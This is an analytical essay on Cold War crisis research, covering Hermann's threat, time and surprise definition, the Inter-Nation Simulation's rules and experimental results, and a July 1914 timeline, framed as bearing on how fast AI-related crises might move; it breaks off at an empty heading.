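# Time pressure and surprise in Cold War crisis simulations, and what they suggest about the pace of AI crises

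## What counts as a crisis: threat, short time and surprise

In a crisis simulation, people play the leaders of states and decide how to respond to an emergency that the organisers have prepared. Armed forces had long used such exercises for training. In the 1960s, some American political scientists turned them into experiments, varying how much time the players had and whether the emergency came as a surprise, and recording how the players' choices changed. The results bear on how fast a crisis over artificial intelligence would move. A confrontation between states over AI, or an emergency that AI systems themselves cause, might leave minutes to decide. It might also build for years, with signs so unclear that the people responsible never treat it as a crisis.

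Haste and surprise were real worries at the time. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 had caught the United States unprepared, and by about 1960 both superpowers were building missiles that could reach the other in roughly half an hour. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how the fear of surprise attack could reinforce itself. Each side might strike first only because it expected the other to, and each would know that the other could reason the same way. A leader with little time to check a warning has little chance to break this cycle.

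In 1914 the great powers of Europe went to war within about five weeks of the murder of an Austrian archduke. Many people in the Cold War believed that leaders had stumbled into that war, hurried along by ultimatums and mobilisation timetables, a view spread by Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962). Some historians, including Fritz Fischer, saw German intent instead. Political scientists could leave that dispute unsettled and still ask the narrower question of whether people decide differently when they are under threat, in a hurry and without a plan.

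### Free-form games and man-machine simulations

Cold War crisis simulations took different forms. In a free-form political-military game, teams write their moves and a control team judges what happens next. The control team relies mostly on its own sense of what is plausible, so the game can include any move a player thinks of, but nobody can run it twice in quite the same way. In a man-machine simulation, people make the decisions and fixed formulas determine the consequences, which staff calculate by hand or by computer. The best known was the Inter-Nation Simulation (INS), which Harold Guetzkow and colleagues built at Northwestern University. Its players ran several states and dealt with one another, while the formulas determined what happened inside each state. Because the formulas stay the same from run to run, an experimenter can change one thing, such as the time allowed, and play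 the game again.

The choice of simulation format can matter a great deal. In 1969 Hayward Alker and Ronald Brunner compared three simulations that started from the same event, a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. According to Vilho Harle's summary in the Finnish review *Kirjallisuuden tarkastelua*, all three placed the trouble in East Germany or Eastern Europe, but only one ended in nuclear war between East and West. That was a political-military exercise played by senior officials with foreign policy experience. No threat of war was evident in the INS, which mostly used students, or in TEMPER, which ran entirely on a computer without players. Alker and Brunner attributed the difference mainly to what went into each exercise. The officials' game named real countries that its players knew well, and the sharpness of the problem contributed to the escalation.

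That may be right, but the exercises differed in players, rules and setting, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Alker and Brunner themselves held that a model's validity depends on its use. For studying how time pressure affects decisions, being able to repeat the game is worth losing a good deal of realism.

### Hermann's three traits

Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that the world had been through forty-seven international political crises since 1961. Charles Hermann, a political scientist at Princeton, had used the INS for the main experiments on crises. He cited Rusk's figure in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969) and complained that the many studies of such events had together taught very little. Writers seldom defined the word "crisis". Many thought every crisis unique, and most wrote the history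 of a single case, which readers forgot when the next crisis came. Hermann wanted a definition that picked out a class of situations, so that researchers could test the effects of a crisis by comparing what leaders do in one with what they do in other situations.

Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, restricts the time they have to respond, and surprises them when it occurs. He hypothesized that people decide in a substantially different way when all three traits are present than when only one or two are. By this definition, the North Korean attack of 1950, the Cuban missiles of 1962 and the 1965 upheaval in the Dominican Republic, to which Washington sent marines, were crises for American leaders. The Soviet ultimatum on Berlin in 1958 and the long quarrel between Greece, Turkey and the Cypriots were not. Hermann thought officials handled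 the excluded events differently, but he did not consider them less important.

The definition refers to what decision-makers perceive, because they act on the situation as they see it. One government can therefore be in a crisis while its opponent is not. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld (1999), in *One-Sided Crises in the International System*, studied such cases and expected them to differ from two-sided crises mainly in how likely they were to turn violent. Hermann also held that each trait has an objective counterpart. An observer can ask how far an event obstructs a goal, how long the situation will last before it changes, how often similar things have happened before, and whether the government has a contingency plan. The last two questions concern surprise, since a surprising event is one that decision-makers did not anticipate and so have no plan ready for.

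Time is the easiest trait to misread. Decision time, in Hermann's sense, lasts until the situation has changed so much that leaders face a different decision. The new decision is often a worse one. The time a person actually has to think before choosing, best called deliberation time, can be far shorter. A president with four days of decision time may spend only twenty minutes considering the choice.

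When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, for example, American officials were at first optimistic about the South Korean army, so nothing seemed to force an early decision about American troops. As the army crumbled, they realized that the invaders would control the entire peninsula unless the United States stepped in quickly. Their decision time would end when the South fell, because President Truman would then have had to decide whether to retake the country rather than whether to help it hold out. He first met his advisers on the evening of Sunday 25 June, took a series of smaller steps over the next few days, and committed ground forces early on Friday 30 June, about four and a half days after the first meeting.

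In Korea, nobody had set a deadline. The end point depended on how fast the South Korean army was collapsing, which Washington could only estimate, and when the estimate changed, officials believed they had less time. Perceived time can therefore differ from clock time. Hermann compared Korea with the Cuban missile crisis, where the end point was the moment the missiles became operational, since some of them might then be fired in retaliation for an attempt to remove them. Kennedy proclaimed the blockade a week after his first meeting. Officials thus had more calendar time in the Cuban crisis than in Korea, and Hermann saw some evidence that the people involved perceived an even larger difference.

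He put both cases near the short end of the scale, and noted that detecting a missile attack already under way would leave even less time. "Short" on this scale therefore ranges from under half an hour to a week, a more than 300-fold difference, so a finding from one end might not hold at the other.

### The situational cube

Threat, time and warning can each vary by degree, and Hermann made them the three axes of a cube. Each of its eight corners is an ideal type of situation, and he expected officials to make decisions in a characteristic way when a situation was close to one of them. He describes all his examples from the American government's point of view.

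| Type | Threat, time, awareness | How Hermann expected officials to decide | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | High, short, surprise | The highest officials decide, ignore normal procedure, lean on analogies and earlier beliefs, and tend to over- or under-react | North Korea's attack, 1950 |
| Innovative | High, extended, surprise | Able people search widely, and ideas that had lacked support get a hearing | Britain's notice in 1947 that it would stop aiding Greece |
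| Inertia | Low, extended, surprise | Offices discuss the matter and none commits itself | Khrushchev's fall, 1964 |
| Circumstantial | Low, short, surprise | Whether anyone decides depends on what else is going on | The Hungarian uprising, 1956 |
| Reflexive | High, short, anticipated | Officials carry out a ready plan with small changes, faster than in a crisis | The Berlin blockade, 1948 |
| Deliberative | High, extended, anticipated | Many agencies take part and bargain hard over rival proposals | The Soviet ultimatum on Berlin, 1961 |
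| Routinized | Low, extended, anticipated | Lower and middle officials follow precedent, or the matter stalls | The yearly question of admitting Communist China to the UN |
| Administrative | Low, short, anticipated | Middle-level officials act fast and search little, and act only if confident | The cover story for a lost U-2 spy plane, 1960 |

Hermann presented these as hypotheses that "may or may not be confirmed by further research", and wrote that other variables might reinforce or alter the effect of the situation. The historical cases do not test them, because he chose each case as an illustration and already knew how it had ended.

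The cube is a guide to how officials will treat an event, but a poor guide to how dangerous the event is. Hermann classed the U-2 incident as low threat because the officials who met on 1 May 1960 believed that the Soviet Union could not produce any substantial evidence of what the plane had been doing. The Soviets then produced the pilot. The stakes had been high all along, but the officials had perceived them as low. Surprise also comes in degrees. American officials had expected a Soviet atomic bomb, but not as early as 1949, and Hermann still counted its arrival as anticipated.

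The contrast in the cube most relevant to speed is between a crisis and a reflexive situation. Both combine high threat with short time, but in a reflexive situation officials have anticipated the problem and probably made a plan. Hermann predicted that they would decide faster than in a crisis, because they have no time to look for major alternatives and, having already thought about the problem, feel little need to. They make small changes to the plan and carry it out.

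His main example, the Berlin airlift, ended well. The Soviets had been restricting traffic to Berlin since January 1948, and by early April General Lucius Clay had proposed to Washington an airlift, at least for the families of American personnel. When the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June, Clay called for an airlift to begin the next day as an interim measure, a response that had mostly been thought through in the spring. About a month later, Truman and his advisers agreed to continue it on a larger scale for as long as the blockade lasted.

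In the U-2 affair, officials had also foreseen the event and prepared a response, but the outcome was worse. Hermann classed the affair as administrative because nobody thought the threat was serious. Officials issued the cover story quickly because it would look less credible if they waited for Soviet charges, and they repeated it after the Soviets announced that they had shot down a spy plane. Their plan relied on a false assumption about the evidence.

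A ready plan lets officials deliberate before the event, which helps a great deal if the event resembles the one the planners had in mind. If it does not, the plan keeps officials from considering options that would have suited the event better, and nobody has time to notice. The risk is different in a crisis in Hermann's sense, where officials have no plan. They fall back on old analogies and on what they already believe about the other side, and may do far too much or far too little.

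### Whether a crisis has to be a surprise

The International Crisis Behavior project, the largest research programme on the subject, dropped surprise from its definition of a crisis. Michael Brecher of McGill University started the project in 1975, and Jonathan Wilkenfeld of the University of Maryland joined him in 1977. It covers 476 international crises since the end of the First World War, and 1,052 foreign policy crises, which are the same events counted once for each state in crisis (Brecher 2018, *A Century of Crisis and Conflict in the International System*). *A Study of Crisis*, by Brecher and Wilkenfeld, gives the project's criteria as a threat to values, time pressure and an increased likelihood of military hostilities. The time available has to be finite but not necessarily short.

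The project doesn't require surprise because it studies how leaders cope as stress mounts, and that can happen even when they saw the trouble coming. *Crises in World Politics* (1982), an early statement of the project's method, includes crises that break out during a war, when a higher threat, greater time pressure and a shift in the military balance change how a government copes and makes decisions. One of its examples is the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954. The defeat followed a siege of nearly two months and probably surprised few people in Paris, so a definition that required surprise would exclude such cases.

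Hermann's own experiments gave the project some support. Nobayashi, in *国際危機研究の枠組* ("A Framework for the Study of International Crisis"), a Japanese review of Hermann's book on them, reports that players made decisions differently in the cube's crisis, innovative and reflexive situations, which combine high threat with short time, surprise or both, than in the other five types. *Crises in World Politics* points out that by 1980 Hermann had dropped surprise as a necessary condition, in an article with Robert Mason. Nobayashi also discusses an objection from Thomas Halper, who argued in 1971 that leaders who feel trapped, or compelled by their own earlier decisions, can begin to decide as they would in a crisis even without surprise.

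The experimental result gives no more reason to drop surprise from the definition of a crisis than to drop short time, because when threat was high, either one was enough. Brecher and Wilkenfeld did not drop the time condition but relaxed it from short to finite time. Crisis, innovative and reflexive situations all differ from the rest, but they may not all produce the same behaviour.

Both definitions have gaps. Hermann's original definition leaves out the Berlin blockade, to which the International Crisis Behavior project devoted a whole volume, and the Berlin ultimatum of 1961, which frightened many people for months. The project's definition includes both, but it groups the airlift, for which Clay had a proposal ready, with Korea, where Washington improvised. A study of whether preparation makes a hurried response better or only faster needs to separate these cases. The project's definition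 also requires a likelihood of war. Brecher and Wilkenfeld said they were studying military-security crises and setting aside economic, political and cultural ones. An AI system that caused great harm with no hostile state behind it would fall outside their definition but could meet Hermann's.

Some scholars defined crises without reference to perceptions. Brecher (1984), in *Système et crise en politique internationale*, describes the approach of Charles McClelland and Edward Azar, for whom a crisis is an unusual burst of dealings between states, above the normal range for the states concerned. Researchers can count such dealings from the public record without guessing what anybody thought. Brecher valued the results as description but objected that the method gave no clear logic for saying when a crisis begins and ends. The method can also miss slow dangers, because a danger to which nobody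 responds produces no burst. Hermann's definition misses them too, to some extent, since a threat that leaves years to respond falls outside the crisis corner of his cube, however grave it is.

Hermann's narrower definition of "crisis" is more useful for questions about pace, but an expected emergency can be just as dangerous and may move faster.

### Judging a decision when nobody knows the right answer

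Testing the claim that haste leads to bad decisions requires a way to tell a bad decision from a sound one that turned out badly. Results alone can't show the difference. Truman's decision on Korea led to a long war and Kennedy's on Cuba did not, but those outcomes also depended on luck and on what North Korea, China and the Soviet Union chose to do.

People may not even agree on how a crisis turned out. Christine Pearson and Judith Clair make this point about companies in an article reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, a financial analyst could call Exxon's handling of the spill a success, because the company could afford the costs, which were lower than those of double hulls and thorough preparation might have been. Crisis management researchers called it a failure, because Exxon had ignored warning signals, planned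 badly and angered the public with its statements.

Brecher suggests comparing the leaders' picture of the situation with the situation itself. The more accurate the picture, the better their chance of success, and failure shows up as a gap between what they wanted and what they got. Historians with open archives can sometimes make this comparison, but it can't help anyone during the crisis. It also takes the leaders' aims as given, so a government that wanted something foolish and got it would score well.

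Researchers usually judge how people made a decision separately from how it turned out. They ask whether people considered several options, looked for information, weighed conflicting goals and heeded warnings. An observer can answer these questions without knowing the right decision, and in a simulation can answer them by counting. Hermann's hypotheses concerned, among other things, how much players searched for information, how many alternative solutions they identified, and how many people shared in the decision. An experimenter can put many groups in the same position and give only some of them less time, so a difference in these counts is good evidence of the effect of having less time.

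Counting the options a group considers, however, measures only what people do after the event has begun, so a reflexive response looks careless even when the planning behind it was careful. By this standard, the officials who started the Berlin airlift within a day considered very little. Searching for more options also takes time. When decision time is short, a group that insists on a fifth option may find that the situation has changed and the first four are no longer available.

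Nobayashi raises the most serious difficulty. Hermann's framework covers how a situation affects the decision process, but not how the process affects the result or what kind of organisation copes well with a crisis. Most people who write about decision-making assume that a thorough process leads to a good outcome, which is plausible, but these experiments did not test it. If players under time pressure consider fewer options, we can conclude that their decisions are worse only by assuming that considering more options leads to better results.

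## The Inter-Nation Simulation and its crisis experiments

Hermann put people in charge of states in the Inter-Nation Simulation (INS) to test whether they look for less information and consider fewer options in a crisis. The game's rules matter for his results because they determine what players can lose and what they can do about it.

Harold Guetzkow, the psychologist who created the INS, had visited the First World War battlefields in northern France as a boy and was a conscientious objector in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he was studying organisations at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. According to Ward's tribute page, *Harold Guetzkow* (1995), the idea came to him over lunch with atomic physicists, who simulated nuclear reactions to save the cost of using a real reactor. Guetzkow wondered whether he could simulate politics too. He joined Northwestern University in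 1957 and developed the simulation there.

Other researchers soon adapted the INS, some of them for teaching. Richard Brody used it to study the spread of nuclear weapons, and John Raser and Wayman Crow used it to study what happens when a state can delay its retaliation. In *National and International Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, Bremer (1970) replaced the players with further rules so that a computer could run the whole game. Bremer first restated the INS formulas with their constants, so readers can work through a period of the game with numbers.

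### How one period works

The simulation divides players into small governments, each running a fictional state. In Hermann's version, a central decision-maker headed the government, and other players handled domestic affairs, foreign affairs and the armed forces. A diagram of the message traffic shows a fifth post labeled ADM. This was probably the "aspiring decision-maker," a politician who wants the leader's job, which the Northwestern group tried in some versions of the game.

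A run of the game has several periods. In each period, players allocate their state's resources, deal with other states, and then learn the consequences, which become the starting position for the next period.

The resources are a single number that stands for everything a state can produce with. Players divide them among consumption, growth and arms, and the same formula applies to each:

output = share of resources × total resources × production rate

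With a rate of 1.4, for example, 100 units of resources put into consumption yield 140 units of consumer goods. Each state has its own three rates. Coplin (1966) notes in *Inter-Nation Simulation and Contemporary Theories of International Relations* that this gives some states an advantage in producing arms and others in producing consumer goods, so they have a reason to trade.

The population uses up the consumer goods at once. Output from the growth share adds to the state's resources for the next period, and output from the arms share adds to its stock of arms. Resources also depreciate by 2, 5 or 10 per cent each period and arms by 20, 30 or 40 per cent, with the rates determined by chance.

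Nobody plays the population. The INS calls its members "validators", because leaders need their approval to stay in office, and formulas calculate how satisfied they are. The most they could consume is what the state would produce if it put all its resources into consumption. The least they will put up with depends on that maximum:

minimum = maximum × (1 − maximum ÷ 380,000)

A poor state with a maximum of 19,000 has a minimum of 18,050, or 95 per cent of what it could produce. A richer state with a maximum of 76,000 has to provide only 80 per cent. Leaders of poor states therefore have very little to spare for arms or growth, whatever happens abroad.

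The players' choice then determines satisfaction with consumption. If C is actual consumption divided by the minimum, and M is the maximum divided by the minimum,

satisfaction with consumption = 1 + 55 × (C − 1) − 41 × M × (C − 1)²

People who receive only the minimum give their leaders a score of 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. More goods raise the score, but each increase adds less than the one before. This levelling-off is stronger in richer states, where M is larger.

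Satisfaction with security depends on the balance of power. A state's strength is its arms, apart from any it holds back to control its own population, plus half its resources:

satisfaction with security = 3 × (strength of the state and its allies ÷ strength of all other states) + 1.3

Overall satisfaction, S, is the average of the scores for consumption and security, the only things the simulated population cared about. Coplin wrote in 1966 that he and Hermann were each trying to add other concerns.

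How much the population's opinion matters depends on the leaders' "decision latitude", L, which runs from 1 in a state where leaders must please the public to 10 in one where they can almost ignore it. The probability that they keep their posts is

chance of keeping office = 0.01 × (11 − L) × S + 0.1 × (L − 1)

Latitude also changes at random, and in Bremer's version it is equally likely to rise by one point, fall by one point or stay the same in each period. The original game let leaders try to increase it, but Bremer dropped this option because players rarely used it.

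The population may rebel if its satisfaction, S, falls below a certain threshold. The probability of revolution then depends on the leaders' latitude and on how much of their arms they have set aside for internal control, up to 30 per cent of the stock. Coplin notes that players preferred to use this coercion only in emergencies, since it leaves them with fewer arms and makes any revolution that does break out more likely to succeed. A revolution destroys a fifth of the state's resources and all the arms set aside for internal control. The new leaders then get two extra points of popular support in the next period and one in the period after that.

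### A worked example

Suppose a state has 50,000 units of resources, a stock of 10,000 arms, and production rates of 1.2 for consumption, 1.0 for growth and 1.2 for arms. Its side in the balance of power is nine tenths as strong as all the other states together. Its players put 90 per cent of their resources into consumption and 5 per cent each into growth and arms.

The population receives 54,000 units of consumer goods, compared with a maximum of 60,000 and a minimum of about 50,500. Growth adds 2,500 units of resources, which exactly replaces a 5 per cent loss to wear. The actual loss depends on luck, and the state ends the period with 51,500 units if it loses 2 per cent and 47,500 if it loses 10 per cent. The 3,000 units of new arms likewise replace a 30 per cent loss. A scare abroad might then lead the players to move 5 per cent of their resources from consumption to arms.

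| | Ordinary budget | After the scare |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, growth, arms (per cent) | 90, 5, 5 | 85, 5, 10 |
| Consumer goods | 54,000 | 51,000 |
| Satisfaction with consumption | 4.55 | 1.51 |
| Satisfaction with security | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.28 | 2.76 |
| Chance of keeping office, latitude 1 | 43% | 28% |
| Chance of keeping office, latitude 5 | 66% | 57% |
| Chance of keeping office, latitude 10 | 94% | 93% |
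| Stock of arms in the next period (at 30 per cent wear) | 10,000 | 13,000 |

The new arms do not raise satisfaction with security until they join the stock in the next period, and even then they help very little. If the state's side has a strength of 90,000 and the other states have 100,000, the extra 3,000 arms raise satisfaction with security by 0.09 points, while the cut in consumption has lowered satisfaction by three points. A government that arms quickly therefore loses support at home immediately, and this hurts it most if its leaders depend on public approval.

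Players have a simulated population to look after and posts they can lose. Without these, a hostile message from another team would have no consequences. An experimenter can therefore create a threat by endangering what players have spent several periods trying to protect. But the simulation's formulas also give leaders reasons to stay calm, so players who refuse to arm in an emergency may be responding to the budget rather than the emergency.

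### Messages, alliances and the clock

Players conduct foreign policy by sending written messages, forming alliances, trading and giving aid, and they can take matters to an international organisation. A newspaper publishes government statements that its editor considers newsworthy. Coplin found no written criteria for newsworthiness and assumed that the editor used his own judgment.

Coplin saw players spend a great deal of effort on who belonged to which bloc, more than he could explain by their need to satisfy the population. Loyalties could also change quickly. In a run at Northwestern in November 1964, an Eastern European state that began firmly in the equivalent of the Soviet bloc suddenly moved to the American one because doing so was more profitable. Real governments have vested interests and habits that make such a move difficult.

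A state's stock of arms is the force it can use in a war. Bremer lists revolutions, trade, aid, arms races and diplomatic conflict among the things his computer version generates, but not wars. The formulas above therefore describe how the balance of power affects a government's popularity before any fighting, not how a war would go.

It is hard to say how much real time a period represents. When Bremer treated a period as a year in his computer version, the simulated states changed much more than Western countries had in recent years. Treating it as a decade gave a better match. An organiser who takes a few minutes away from the players shortens their deliberation time. But their budget decisions cover a year or a decade, so there is no way to convert those minutes into the hours or days of decision time that a real government would have.

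### Hermann's experiment

Hermann ran his experiment in the autumn of 1963 at a naval training centre, with 325 US Navy petty officers as players. There were eleven runs of seven periods each, with about thirty players per run if nobody played twice. Nobayashi's review of Hermann's 1969 book, *Crises in Foreign Policy*, gives these figures and lists each hypothesis with its result. The work had a military audience from the start, and Hermann's list of *Publications* shows that he delivered a report called *Crisis in Foreign Policy Making* to Project Michelson at the Naval Ordnance Test Station in China Lake, California, in April 1965.

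Coplin thought that people often took the INS to be mainly a tool for studying decision-making, because decisions inside each state were its most controlled part, whereas Guetzkow himself was interested in how states dealt with one another. Hermann did want to study decision-making, so he made the governments more like real organisations. He defined each player's role, gave some players authority over others, and set up indirect channels of communication. He also wrote instructions meant to get the central decision-maker working with the domestic official, and the foreign official with the military official.

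Only the first pair formed, judging by the number of written messages. Most communication went to the central decision-maker instead of passing between the pairs as Hermann had intended. Small governments may naturally work this way, but the participants were also petty officers, who are used to a chain of command. Either way, the groups were centralised before the emergency, which should have made any further concentration of authority harder to detect.

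The emergencies came in the final period of each run, when the players knew their state and cared enough about its position for a threat to matter to them. But if the players knew that the game was about to end, that may explain some of their behaviour. People may be more willing to attack, or less willing to build trust, when they will not have to live with the consequences. This should not distort a comparison between crises and other situations if both came at the end, but it could make players in all situations look more aggressive than they would have been in the middle of a game.

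Hermann wrote in a 1969 chapter that experimental data supported his view that each trait has an objective counterpart, and cited a forthcoming chapter, "Threat, Time, and Surprise", which appeared in 1972 in a book he edited on international crises. This is some evidence that the experiment created real differences between situations, and that the results do not depend only on which players felt alarmed.

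Neither Hermann's 1969 chapter nor Nobayashi's review explains how the organisers raised or lowered each trait, or how many minutes counted as a short time. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in pace, because a result that holds when people have ten minutes instead of thirty might not hold when they have two minutes or two days.

Hermann followed the players' decisions through their written messages, recordings of their meetings, and questionnaires filled in after a period. He then used statistical tests to compare crises with other situations, but the number of observations is a concern. If each run counted as one case, eleven runs would provide hardly more than one example of each of the situational cube's eight types. Counting each state separately gives more cases, but the states in a run react to one another, so their decisions are not independent.

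### What changed in a crisis, and what did not

Hermann tested 26 hypotheses. The results confirmed thirteen and failed to confirm ten. For the other three, his sources, such as messages and questionnaires, gave conflicting results. If he used the common 5 percent significance threshold, chance alone would produce one or two confirmations out of 26. Thirteen is far more than that, although several of the hypotheses overlap.

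Fourteen of them predicted a direct difference between crises and other situations.

| What Hermann expected in a crisis | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaders are more likely to take action | Sources disagreed |
| They take more hostile action against whoever caused the situation | Confirmed |
| They take more exploratory action towards whoever caused it | Confirmed |
| They take less cooperative action towards whoever caused it | Confirmed |
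| They search less for information to define the situation | Not confirmed |
| They search less for different solutions | Sources disagreed |
| They identify fewer solutions | Sources disagreed |
| Fewer people exercise authority in the decision | Confirmed |
| They agree more often about which national goals are affected | Confirmed |
| They give higher priority to the goal most affected | Not confirmed |
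| They have less confidence that their decision will protect the goal | Confirmed |
| They search more for support for their decision | Confirmed |
| They communicate more within their own government | Confirmed |
| They communicate more with other states and outside bodies | Not confirmed |

The experiment gave little support to any part of the usual picture of a hurried crisis, in which people stop looking for information, seize on one or two options and act. Players did not reliably search less for information about what was happening. Whether they considered fewer solutions, and whether they were more likely to act, depended on which source Hermann used. James Robinson, whose definition of crisis Hermann had revised, worked with Charles and Margaret Hermann on a separate study of search under crisis in political games and simulations.

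One possible explanation is that the traits of a crisis have opposite effects on search. Hermann thought that high threat motivates people to investigate a problem, and that in an innovative situation they also have enough time to do it. In a crisis the threat should still make them want to search, but the short time limits how much they can do. The net result could be more search or less, or could differ between measures. Comparing crises with all other situations cannot separate these two effects. Comparing them with innovative situations alone would be better, because both combine high threat with surprise and differ only in the time available.

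Players did become more hostile and less cooperative towards whoever had caused the situation. They also took more exploratory action, which suggests they were still trying to learn. They talked more among themselves, but not reliably more to other states. This combination is worrying because a government that becomes more hostile without communicating more with other states gives its opponent little help in interpreting the hostility.

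The deciding group became smaller, as Hermann had expected. He had also predicted that leaders would remain anxious after a crisis decision and look for support from allies and others. The results fit this well, since players in a crisis had less confidence that their decision would work and put more effort into finding support for it. A group that doubts its own decision might be easier to persuade to change course, though looking for support is different from looking for criticism.

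Internal conflict is harder to judge. Hermann expected leaders in a crisis to control personal antagonism because they felt they had to agree in the end, but none of the 26 hypotheses tests this directly. Players agreed more often in crises about which national goals were affected, but people can agree on a goal and still quarrel about how to protect it. The only hypothesis about emotional conflict was that it would be less likely to stop a government from acting in a crisis than at other times, and the results did not confirm it.

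Hermann varied the time that players had to decide, but none of the hypotheses concerned how long they took. The experiment therefore did not test his prediction that officials decide faster in a reflexive situation than in a crisis. For a question about pace, this is perhaps the experiment's most disappointing feature.

### When players acted

The remaining twelve hypotheses concerned what makes action more or less likely in a crisis. The results confirmed five of them. Players were more likely to act if they thought a hostile state had caused the situation, or that someone had caused it deliberately, and less likely to act if a friendly state was responsible. They were also more likely to act if they believed their state's survival was in danger, or if the threatened goal had been important to them before the crisis. Since the crisis itself did not reliably raise the priority of the goal,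 players seem to have acted on priorities they already held.

Much therefore depended on whom the players blamed. Leaders who fall back on a mistaken earlier opinion of the other side can respond with hostility to something that was never hostile.

Hermann expected players to be less likely to act if they thought the situation had arisen by accident, or if they found it ambiguous. These were two of the hypotheses that the results did not confirm. Accidents and ambiguity may still make a difference, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. But the experiment provides no evidence for the comforting assumption that people will hold back when they are unsure what has happened.

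Strength also made no reliable difference to whether states acted in a crisis, though Hermann had expected stronger states to be more likely to act. Nobayashi connects this result with research on July 1914, which suggested that leaders who knew they were weaker went to war anyway.

In the last four predictions on this list, Hermann expected four factors that normally hold a government back to be less likely to do so in a crisis. These were a narrow search for proposals, having only a few proposals to consider, emotional conflict within the group, and having fewer people with authority. The results confirmed none of the four predictions, although an effect should have been visible here if a crisis made people rush past their normal caution.

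Nobayashi goes further and takes Hermann's results as evidence against the sociologist Theodore Abel, who argued in 1941 that leaders never decide on war from emotional, irrational motives. Nobayashi cites the hypotheses on the search for solutions, the number of solutions and the players' confidence. This seems to me too strong a reading even of that evidence, since the sources disagreed on the first two hypotheses. Players did have less confidence in their decisions, but low confidence in a hard choice made with little warning is reasonable. Nobayashi is more convincing in adding that the effect of stress varies between people and depends on personality and the organisation as well as on the situation.

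### Whether the traits work together

Hermann had expected that a situation would stand apart from others only if it combined high threat, short decision time and surprise, but high threat with either of the other two was enough.

No single trait was enough to make a situation stand out. This was true of short time, as in an administrative situation, of surprise, and even of high threat, as when leaders see a serious danger coming and have plenty of time to respond. Short time and surprise together were not enough either if the threat was low. To stand out, a situation needed high threat and at least one of the other two traits.

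Having little time to respond should change how people decide only if they also think something important is at stake. When a serious threat comes as a surprise, people may behave differently even if they have a long time to respond, so giving leaders more time might not return them to their normal way of deciding.

Nobayashi does not say how much each part of the decision process changed, so his account cannot show whether surprise or short decision time matters more. Planning ahead removes surprise, and delaying an opponent's move adds time. Finding out which helps more requires comparing crisis, innovative and reflexive situations.

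### Other evidence on time pressure

Six years after Hermann's book, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) concluded more confidently, from a wider review, that time pressure does harm. Their *Crisis Management: Psychological and Sociological Factors in Decision Making*, written for the Office of Naval Research and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, condensed over a hundred studies into 81 propositions. They considered fifteen areas well enough supported to guide policy. In one of these areas, they found that people who perceive greater time pressure consider fewer alternatives, decide before they have to, and choose wrongly more often.

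This contradicts the INS results less than it seems to. Shapiro and Gilbert's proposition is about time pressure, while Hermann's hypotheses were about crises, in which high threat may push people to search harder. Having less time could quite possibly reduce the number of options people consider, while a crisis as a whole has no consistent effect.

Their standard of proof was also fairly low. They accepted a finding if at least two studies with sound methods supported it and it either came from real-world decisions or seemed intuitively applicable to them. A laboratory finding about individuals solving problems could therefore qualify without anyone having tested it on a government. I would put more weight on the direction of the effect than on its size.

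The claim that people who feel hurried may decide before they have to is the most interesting one for pace, because none of Hermann's 26 hypotheses covers it. If it is true, the length of a crisis depends partly on how much time leaders think is left, and an opponent or adviser can shorten the crisis just by persuading them that time is running out.

Shapiro and Gilbert recommended that governments diagnose a crisis early and do everything possible to extend the time before they must decide. They also advised using an established group with regular procedures, because they found that such groups perform better than ones assembled for the occasion. They thought research had left several questions unanswered, including the point at which increasing stress stops helping people and begins to harm them.

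## July 1914 replayed in the laboratory and measured in the archives

Hermann's petty officers dealt with invented emergencies, so nobody could compare their choices with those of real leaders in the same position. Two years earlier, in the summer of 1961, Charles and Margaret Hermann had used the INS to replay the crisis of July 1914. They disguised the events, had Northwestern students play the statesmen, and compared the results with the historical record. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes the two runs. Meanwhile, a group at Stanford University was studying the diplomatic documents of 1914 for signs of hostility, hurry and narrowing options. The naval station at China Lake helped pay for both projects.

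### Twenty-five days, then five

The crisis of 1914 began slowly. Zagare (2009), in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, and the Hermanns give most of the dates below.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 June | An assassin kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo |
| First week of July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia |
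| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum, with 48 hours to answer |
| 24 July | Russian ministers agree in principle to mobilise part of their forces if Austria-Hungary attacks |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Austrian gunboats shell Belgrade; Russia orders general mobilisation, then cancels it and mobilises against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation again; France alerts troops along the German border |
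| 31 July | Austria-Hungary begins general mobilisation; Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising |
| 1 August | France and Germany begin general mobilisation; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

Austria-Hungary took 25 days after the assassination to deliver its demands to Serbia, gave Serbia two days to answer, and declared war three days after that. Germany then gave Russia half a day to answer an ultimatum. Governments that acted later generally had less time.

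Vienna was slow for several reasons. The Hungarian prime minister at first opposed an attack, and many soldiers were on leave for the harvest. Vienna also held the ultimatum back until the French president had left St Petersburg, so that French and Russian leaders could not agree on a reply face to face and other governments would have less time to deliberate.

Even so, as Zagare notes, no European government had made an irrevocable choice as late as 27 July. The great powers were at war within five days.

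By the end of July, several governments were in what Hermann would call a reflexive situation, with a response ready, so the last week of the month does not fit neatly into the crisis corner of his cube. The murder surprised everyone, and the ultimatum surprised most governments outside Vienna and Berlin. But the Russian ministers had decided on 24 July how they would respond to an Austrian attack, and they carried out that decision when the attack came. The German army also had a detailed plan for war.

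### Two runs with disguised history

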